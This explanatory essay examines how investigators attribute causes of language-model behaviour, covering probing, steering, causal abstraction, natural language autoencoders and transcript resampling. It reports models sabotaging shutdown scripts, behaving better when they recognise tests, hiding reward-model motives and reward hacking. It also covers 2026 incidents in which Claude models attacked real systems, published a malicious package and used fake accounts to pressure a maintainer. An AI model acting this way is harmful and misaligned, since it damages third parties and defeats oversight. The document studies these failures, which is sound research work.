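Halpern's solution is to include in the causal model whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

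Backup heads in language models work the same way. In the earlier example of self-repair, disabling *a* changes the output only if *b*, the inactive backup, is frozen at its observed value of 0, but that change is enough to make *a* an actual cause.

| Observed case | Does *a* pass the "but for" test? | Cause under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough, both active | No | *a* and *b* together |
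| Both units are necessary, both active | Yes | *a*, and separately *b* |
| *b* is an inactive backup | No | *a* |

Rerunning the backup model with *b* free and with *b* frozen gives correct answers to two different questions. This supports Joshi and colleagues' demand that a counterfactual claim specify what stays fixed, even when the investigator knows the entire network. To determine whether disabling *a* would have prevented the incident, the investigator must leave *b* free to respond, and the answer is no. *b* should stay at 0 if the question is which part produced the output that night, and the answer is then *a*. An incident report could easily need both answers.

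The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the causal model records only who threw, and not whose rock hit, Suzy's and Billy's throws have identical roles, and the definition treats them as a joint cause. Similarly, an analysis of whole layers might identify a joint cause where an analysis of individual attention heads would find one active head and one backup.

### Finding joint causes in a large network

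Woydt and colleagues have developed the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause in a causal model without feedback loops. In their tests on random models with true-or-false variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so an investigator would have to narrow down the candidates before using it.

For backups, Mueller suggests disabling the parts already found and checking whether new parts then begin to matter. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because there is no obvious place to start. As a compromise, Mueller proposes greedy search, which adds the most useful part to a set at each step. But in the two-unit model, removing either unit alone has no effect, so a greedy search that only removes parts has no basis for choosing its first step. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller also recommends testing in the denoising direction, which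 reveals both units.

### Chains of causes that do not connect

Investigators often build an explanation from separate causal links. For example, they might find that the sentence "This ships tonight" activates a head, and that the head affects whether the agent deletes the test. Even if both findings are correct, the sentence may not have affected the deletion.

Mueller illustrates the mistake with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. As an equation,

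survival = min(1, 1 + duck − boulder),

where "duck" is 1 whenever "boulder" is 1. With a boulder and no ducking, survival is 0. With no boulder and no ducking, it is 1, the same as in the actual case.

The coding agent could contain a similar arrangement. Suppose the sentence makes the agent more likely to delete the test but also activates a head that makes deletion less likely by the same amount. Disabling the head would raise the deletion rate, and removing the sentence would deactivate the head. But removing the sentence would leave the deletion rate unchanged, because the two effects cancel.

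Mueller expects such broken chains to be common in neural networks. Halpern gives one condition that would rule them out. The first cause must be able to bring about every possible value of the middle step, and every path to the outcome must run through that step. A single neuron or head rarely meets this condition, because many others influence the same output. The whole running sum after a layer may meet it but is much harder to interpret.

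Investigators may still want to keep parts with no effect on the final output, because these can explain how other parts arise. Mueller looked at a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that continues numbered lists. In the published circuit, a layer 3 feature that predicts the next number has no inputs. Mueller searched for parts that affect this feature, rather than the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These explain how the layer 3 feature arises. To claim that any of them affected the answer in a particular run, an investigator would have to change that feature in that run and check whether the answer changes.

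## From an activation to a named cause

Patching can show that an activation affects the output, but an activation is only a list of numbers. Suppose a safety test gives the coding agent an easy chance to cheat, and the agent doesn't take it. An investigator who writes "it behaved well because it thought it was being tested" is claiming both that some activation affected the agent's behavior and that this activation represented the agent's belief that it was being tested.

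Three findings could support naming test recognition as the cause of a model's misbehaviour. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, might distinguish tests from ordinary use. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, might change the behaviour. Or experiments might show that the model itself works out whether it is being tested and acts on the result. The causal claim is about the model's own computation, and probing and steering can both succeed when that claim is false.

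### Information that a model doesn't use

Most probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. If a probe predicts a property on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property, though later layers may not use it.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing with patching in a 12-layer vision model they had trained to count black shapes. The model cuts an image into squares and computes activations for each square, called a token. It takes its answer from an extra token, CLS. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the count from a single token, and separately copied tokens between runs on images with different counts.

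| Token | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A shape's token, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| A shape's token, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

By the final layers, the shapes' tokens contain the count, but CLS no longer seems to receive information from them. In the middle layers, CLS already contains the count, but Huang and Chang suspect that the other tokens are still writing to it, so a patch to CLS there has no lasting effect. They call this account preliminary.

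The first row of the table is the more surprising one. Copying the token of a shape that appeared in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2. The token must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image, even though the probe could barely detect it. That information was imprecise, since with three shapes in one image and only one of them in the other, the same patch raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

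This result came from one small network with artificial images, but one counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. A probe could easily detect "This ships tonight" in the coding agent's activations because they encode the prompt, whether or not the sentence has anything to do with the deleted test. A failed probe also doesn't rule out that a component contributed to the misbehavior.

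### Directions that change behaviour

Steering is an intervention, so it supports a claim about how adding a given vector at a given strength affects behaviour. It doesn't show that the vector represents the concept it is labelled with.

For example, suppose an agent has an internal variable *t* that is 1 when the prompt looks like a test, and another, *c*, that measures caution. The agent mentions tests when *t* is above 0.5 and cheats when *c* is below 0.5. Caution depends only on how harmful the action is, so *t* has no influence on cheating. In the observed run, both variables are 1. A researcher builds a "test" vector that happens to point equally along both variables, and subtracts it.

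| Change | New (*t*, *c*) | Mentions tests? | Cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | Yes | No |
| Set *t* alone to 0 | (0, 1) | No | No |
| Subtract (1, 1)/√2 | (0.29, 0.29) | No | Yes |

The middle row shows that recognising a test was not why the agent behaved well, although the steering result in the last row suggests it was. A probe would not have ruled out that explanation, because *t* does distinguish tests from ordinary use.

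### Comparing a network with an algorithm

To show that a model computes and uses a variable, researchers can write down an algorithm that contains the variable and check whether the network behaves like the algorithm under intervention. Geiger and colleagues develop the theory of this approach, called causal abstraction, which aims to describe the network faithfully in terms people understand.

The algorithm is a high-level causal model with a few named variables. A mapping assigns part of the network's activations to each variable. The test is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network.

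In one example task, a model is given two pairs of symbols and must decide whether the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes *left* (whether the first pair matches) and *right* (whether the second pair matches), and answers "yes" if *left* equals *right*.

| Run | *left* | *right* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A A, B C | true | false | no |
| Source input: D E, F F | false | true | no |
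| Base input with the source's *left* | false | false | yes |

The researcher now runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations mapped to *left* with their values from the source run. If the network implements the algorithm, it should output "yes", even though it doesn't output "yes" for either input alone. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

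For evaluation awareness, the algorithm might have one variable for "this looks like a test" and another for "this action is harmful". An investigator would copy only the activations mapped to the first variable from an ordinary conversation into a test, then check whether the model acts as the algorithm predicts. This is much more demanding than pushing activations along a direction until the model's behavior changes. But it requires a mapping, which researchers usually find by training it to make the swaps succeed.

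### Mappings that fit almost anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible output. Each activation then identifies its input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore do the algorithm's computation itself, by working out the value of any variable from the activation and picking a new activation that gives the required answer.

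Their experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that mappings could also fit networks that couldn't do the task. For the indirect object task, they used an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. Flexible mappings reached near-perfect accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fitted the model almost perfectly at every step. A linear mapping came close only in the fully trained model.

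One reply is that the theorem proves that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this and compare their construction to extreme overfitting. A mapping they tested failed on sentences with names absent from its training data, but some of their mappings for random networks worked on new examples that were more like the training data.

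Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks have done so. The restriction may therefore exclude few real cases, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which wouldn't find a non-linear one. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the concept is linear, but admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination toward them.

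Linear mappings can also find variables that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a variable that makes the next verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. Yet a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a coordinate that passed the swap test. The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that pushes the verb towards singular or plural, so a swap turned a difference in gender into a push on the verb. This is a broader version of the subspace problem that Makelov and colleagues described, because both directions can be active on ordinary text.

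That rule is implausible, but the same method also found a plausible variable, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Swapping its value in Llama-3.1-8B changed the tens digit as carrying would. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated, so the small drop is strong evidence against the variable, but not proof.

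Plotting the two dimensions also showed the problem. For real subject-verb agreement, prompts with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the invented gender rule, prompts of both kinds lay where the intervention changed nothing, and the verb changed along a different diagonal. A variable that a model uses should have different values on natural inputs that lead to different behaviour, and an investigator can check this without steering.

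### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because safety tests are supposed to predict behaviour in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as delete evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of them, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have been better behaved than its predecessor or only better at spotting tests.

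Anthropic's researchers first compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several sparse autoencoder latents related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most on the misalignment tests. They chose four of these latents and six others that seemed relevant. They also made four contrast vectors by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". Then they steered against each of the 14 vectors at every token.

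| Condition | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Steering against ten random latents, one at a time | 0% |
| Steering against the 14 chosen vectors, one at a time | 0% to 5% for most, 8–9% at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11% |

Steering against any of the 14 vectors also made the model mention tests much less often. The random latents had a smaller effect.

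The random latents are a good control for the possibility that any push of this size causes misbehaviour. The control is weaker for the contrast vectors, because the random latents had the same length as the chosen latents, but the researchers did not standardise the lengths of the contrast vectors. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, at a strength the researchers had tuned to produce large effects, so it probably overstates that vector's effect on new scenarios.

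Comparing against random directions also can't rule out a mixed vector like the one in the earlier example, which lowered *t* and *c* together. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrast sentences don't mention good or bad conduct and the latents don't appear to encode ethics. This suggests that the researchers didn't put ethical content into the vectors, but the model may have learned its own association between fictional scenarios and cautious behaviour.

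Steering can also damage the model. The researchers discarded transcripts full of garbled text, but subtler damage may remain. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one contrast vector subtracted, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of the test contributed to the refusal, but also suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action, or simply impaired its reasoning. The two runs support the claim that subtracting this vector would have changed the outcome, but they don't establish that the model refused because it recognised a test.

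The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. Steering led to misaligned actions in at most a few of the 50, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the steered model's rate stayed at zero. So evaluation awareness, at least as these vectors capture it, can't account for most of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4.

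Anthropic also checked whether the latents mattered without steering. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four latents predicted good or bad conduct slightly better than chance. The test used the natural variation that the gender rule lacked, but it found only a weak correlation, which might arise if the more artificial scenarios were also less tempting.

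Anthropic has repeated the steering experiment on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, steering mainly caused a modest rise in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This could mean the model would be less safe in real use than in tests. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and the same check would then protect it in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* and says it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, steering again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

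Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The vision model showed the same gap between what a probe can detect and what affects the output.

A small steering effect doesn't prove that evaluation awareness matters little, because the steering vector may capture only part of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker more often when the prompt looks like an evaluation. A sentence in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors worked less well. Stronger steering is not a simple fix, because the effect of steering differs between models and strong steering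 can degrade their general performance (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

### Turning activations into text

A probe or a contrast vector requires someone to choose the concept in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that doesn't. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone.

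The researchers first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, while training the reconstructor to reduce its errors. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, accuracy rose from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

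This training doesn't reward a text for being true. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. In tests, paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the texts' ordinary meaning.

The explanations still contain many false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. These checks cover claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, but nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects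 a test" in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether such readings changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any token's explanation mentioned an evaluation. They generally counted test transcripts as aware more often than transcripts from real use. Steering the model towards or against evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a standard coding benchmark, against less than 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations. In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

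These percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes something. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would tend to raise them. Some of the explanations counted as showing awareness only mentioned that a task matched a benchmark's format, and a model can recognise a format without acting differently because of it. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it might infer things that aren't in the activation.

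Editing an explanation can give evidence about whether the model uses what the explanation names. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Because the edit didn't mention the desired answer, this result supports the name "reward" better than the same result from a vector that directly promotes odd numbers would. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public interface.

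Explanations can also suggest a cause to test by other means. In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

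The auditing benchmark tests whether such hints help uncover a hidden motive. Researchers trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor questions the target and succeeds if it shows that the target knows about these biases in reward models. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

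The NLA therefore made success several times as likely, but at least 85% of these audits still failed. The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. NLAs also didn't help auditors find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When auditors could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, searching alone worked well, and adding an NLA gave no benefit.

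## How investigators looked for causes after the 2026 Claude incidents

Investigators of real misbehaviour have relied less on activations than on the simpler method of editing the text a model reads and running the model again. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind used this method to test an explanation of shutdown resistance. The research group Palisade had found that some models, partway through a set of maths problems, sabotage a script that is about to shut them down. The models might have a survival drive, or they might be unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority.

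When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow the shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers added that this instruction took precedence over all others, it complied every time, even if they also told it that a newer model would replace it. A survival drive should have made the model less likely to comply when told about its replacement, so the results favour conflicting instructions as the explanation. They don't rule out a weak survival drive that a clear enough order overrides.

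Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Models' resistance to shutdown depended on how clearly they were told to allow it and where that instruction appeared. They followed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The wording and position of a prompt edit are therefore part of the intervention, and one edit may have no effect even if another with the same content does.

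### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

The four incidents in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment happened during hacking exercises whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, in which Claude regularly called the internet simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone.

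The July explanation combined two claims: that Claude believed the targets were simulated, and that it would not have attacked them otherwise. A model that writes "this is a simulation" and then attacks may be acting on that belief, or it may be making an excuse for something it would do anyway. Rereading the transcript can't show which is true, because the text would be the same in either case.

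Transcript resampling can help investigators find causes. They cut a recorded run at some point, edit the text before the cut, and have the model continue from there many times. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate replies from programs and websites, and a language model to judge whether each continuation contained the harmful action. The difference in how often the action appears with and without the edit measures the edit's effect from that point in that run.

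Anthropic cautions that invented replies may not resemble real ones, and that the text before the cut still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may continue. The automated judges may also be miscalibrated, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Throughout, the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated.

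The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. They showed each tool output (the text that a program or website returned) to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning treated about 1% of the outputs as signs of the real internet and 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address whether the remaining 27% were real.

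The two percentages measure different things, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But the original model's silence doesn't explain the gap, since of the outputs on which it took a position, it called fewer than 2% real. A more serious problem is that the copies hadn't read the instructions, which said there was no internet access. A careful reader of those instructions would also have discounted some signs that the outputs were real. The comparison shows that context changed how the model read the evidence, but the two percentages aren't enough to show that the change was a bias.

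Follow-up questions supply some of what is missing. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, although signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, which replaced the overlong transcript with a summary but changed nothing in the outside world.

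The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. The share that acknowledged harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. As Anthropic points out, answers that contradict each other can't all be honest reports of a belief. The contradictions weaken the first half of the July explanation but don't establish that the model secretly knew the truth.

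Resampling can test only the second half, that the belief caused the attack. At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. The researchers edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more simulated, for example by changing the certificate information, and sampled the next five turns. When the evidence pointed to a real internet, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw. Such edits at action 58 also made no significant difference to its actions.

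So a large change in what the model wrote had no detectable effect on what it did. The unchanged average could hide attacks that the edit prevented and others that it triggered, but it is hard to see why evidence of a real target would trigger an attack. The more important caution is that the 88% is a share of runs, not a degree of confidence. A model can write that a target might be real while putting the chance at 5%, as Mythos 5 did in one follow-up answer. The result shows that admitting the possibility wasn't enough to stop the model, but not whether a firmer belief would have stopped it.

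Anthropic tested that too, by adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The observed rate of uploading the package by the original route fell to 0% for as long as Anthropic followed the continuations, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload it. Part of the July explanation therefore still holds, since unambiguous notice that the target was real would have diverted Mythos 5. But the model didn't need to be confident that it was in a simulation to attack, because it attacked at the same rate when it had acknowledged doubt.

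### Reminders that wear off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 carried on partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They placed it near the harmful actions and varied how many of the model's turns came between the message and the action.

| Turns between reminder and action | Runs that stopped |
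|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. The table is good evidence that the reminder's position matters, but momentum isn't the only possible explanation. Models may give less weight to any older text, whatever comes after it. Or, if the turns after the reminder came from the original recording, they showed the model ignoring the reminder, and it might have imitated that. Placing the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations.

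Whatever the mechanism, the effect is large enough that resampling can mislead investigators who test the reminder at only one position. An investigator who tested it only at a distance of three turns would have reported that scope instructions fail more often than they work, while one who tested it only in the last turn would have reported that they nearly always work.

### Two models that responded to different facts

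An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an outside company's system after its assigned target shut down. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was in a replica. Near the end, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped the attack.

In the transcript, the model appears to stop because it recognises the company. But when Anthropic resampled from that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. When Anthropic replaced the real company name with an invented one, it never stopped. If these rates are accurate, the real name was necessary for stopping but far from sufficient. The original transcript alone would have suggested a much more dependable safeguard. Anthropic is unsure how to extrapolate the 5.5% to longer runs. If every ten actions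 gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time, but if the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop.

The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling. When they inserted a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped in 100% of runs. It stopped in 14% when the inserted text was neutral, and in 0% when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. The neutral insertion is the right comparison, because inserting any text seems to have raised the rate above the 5.5% baseline.

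Anthropic tested the two models differently, so the results don't establish that beliefs governed the research model's actions but not those of Mythos 5. For the research model, Anthropic inserted a conclusion into the reasoning, whereas for Mythos 5 it mostly edited the evidence and let the model draw its own conclusion. The nearest equivalent for Mythos 5 is the line that called the host live and not a replica, and that line also changed the model's actions. The research model did stop much more readily than Mythos 5 when Anthropic offered it a way out. Given a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target.

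When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, the model also agreed, at least partly, in every sampled answer. But the question was leading, because it included the claim that the model had explained away the results that pointed to a real internet. The answers show that the model will accept this criticism, but they don't show that it had recognised the bias earlier.

The Claude Opus 4.7 incident is the clearest case of investigators using resampling to decide between two explanations. The model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional company in its exercise, and in its reasoning it explicitly described the site and its users as real. It might have attacked because it didn't care whether targets were real, or because it assumed it had permission. Anthropic tested these explanations by separately editing whether the target was real and whether the model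 had permission.

| Edit to the transcript | Runs with any action against the real system | Runs that went beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. If the measured rates are exact, the formula for the probability of necessity implies that the banner would have prevented contact with the system in at least two thirds of the runs where it occurred. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of reruns, so reading its reasoning would not have shown investigators that permission mattered most.

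### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements, using tools such as the template lens, or T-lens. For a given word, the T-lens averages the activations that come just before that word in a large body of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state like the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if it writes something else.

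In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, scores for words of uncertainty such as "probably" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Investigators also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short description. Of 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a description indicating that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such language.

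Anthropic rightly treats these results as weak. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. The T-lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points, and the state that precedes "probably" may reflect the subject of a sentence more than doubt about it. The 19% needs a baseline from passages where nobody would expect hidden knowledge, because an autoencoder that often describes things as real would produce such cases by chance. A description could also contain "real" because a web page loaded properly, which could also happen in a good simulation.

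The researchers also applied the autoencoder to the model's answers to follow-up questions. Among 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, 103 had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's benign explanation is that these descriptions may only summarise the text, because the model was arguing that it was in a simulation and was likely to continue the task afterwards. For the research model, such descriptions appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. They did not appear reliably in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is useful, but the same pattern would appear if the descriptions only summarised the text, because answers that end in stopping contain no argument for continuing.

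To settle why Mythos 5 attacked, investigators would have had to change the supposed doubt inside the model and see whether the attack rate changed, even if the reading had been perfect. The same is true of a probe.

### The search for a cause in training

Why Mythos 5 reasoned this way depends on how training shaped it. Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had a language model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6, but several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, with averages up to 5.9. These results don't fit the simple explanation that something unique to Mythos 5's training created the bias.

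Investigators considered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, as a possible cause of the biased reasoning. If the rewards favoured such reasoning, it should become more common as training goes on. Anthropic's classifier flagged mild cases, such as arguing that a shortcut is within the letter of the rules, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's practice runs early in this training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. Rates in other models were also flat or falling. This is evidence against a steady reward for the habit, but Anthropic says it is unclear how the mild cases relate to the severe reasoning in the incident. The habit could also become more severe without becoming more frequent.

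A closer match was reckless or dishonest behaviour that the model excused by calling the environment simulated. Anthropic found it in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's practice runs, mainly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Within those tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Because the environments really were simulated, models could plausibly have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. However, Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, and still behaved better than Mythos 5 in most of Anthropic's later tests.

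Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, where a model learns to collect rewards without doing the task as intended. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack carried out a simulated attack, modelled on an incident at OpenAI, in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models tested did so, including Mythos 5. So the experiment shows that such training can produce an attack, but it doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did.

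The best evidence comes from changing the training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was not trained on these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, researchers started from a shared checkpoint midway through training and added a broader set of such alignment tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to about 2.8 with the added tasks, compared with 4.1 in the released model.

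This is the kind of controlled comparison needed to answer questions about training, and it supports the claim that more alignment tasks would have reduced the bias on these twelve scenarios. Anthropic concludes that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that likely contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The omission can't be the origin of the bias, however, because the bias was already stronger at the shared checkpoint than in either finished version. The experiment also used more tasks than the ones Anthropic had left out, and nobody reran the incident with the retrained model. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

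### The October investigations

Two organisations were able to study the same behaviour in a separate incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing models on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

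UK AISI was more careful at the start than Anthropic had been in July. In its *Incident Report*, published that August, investigators wrote that they could not yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The fuller analyses followed on October 23. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams had shared and discussed their findings, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than if they had never spoken.

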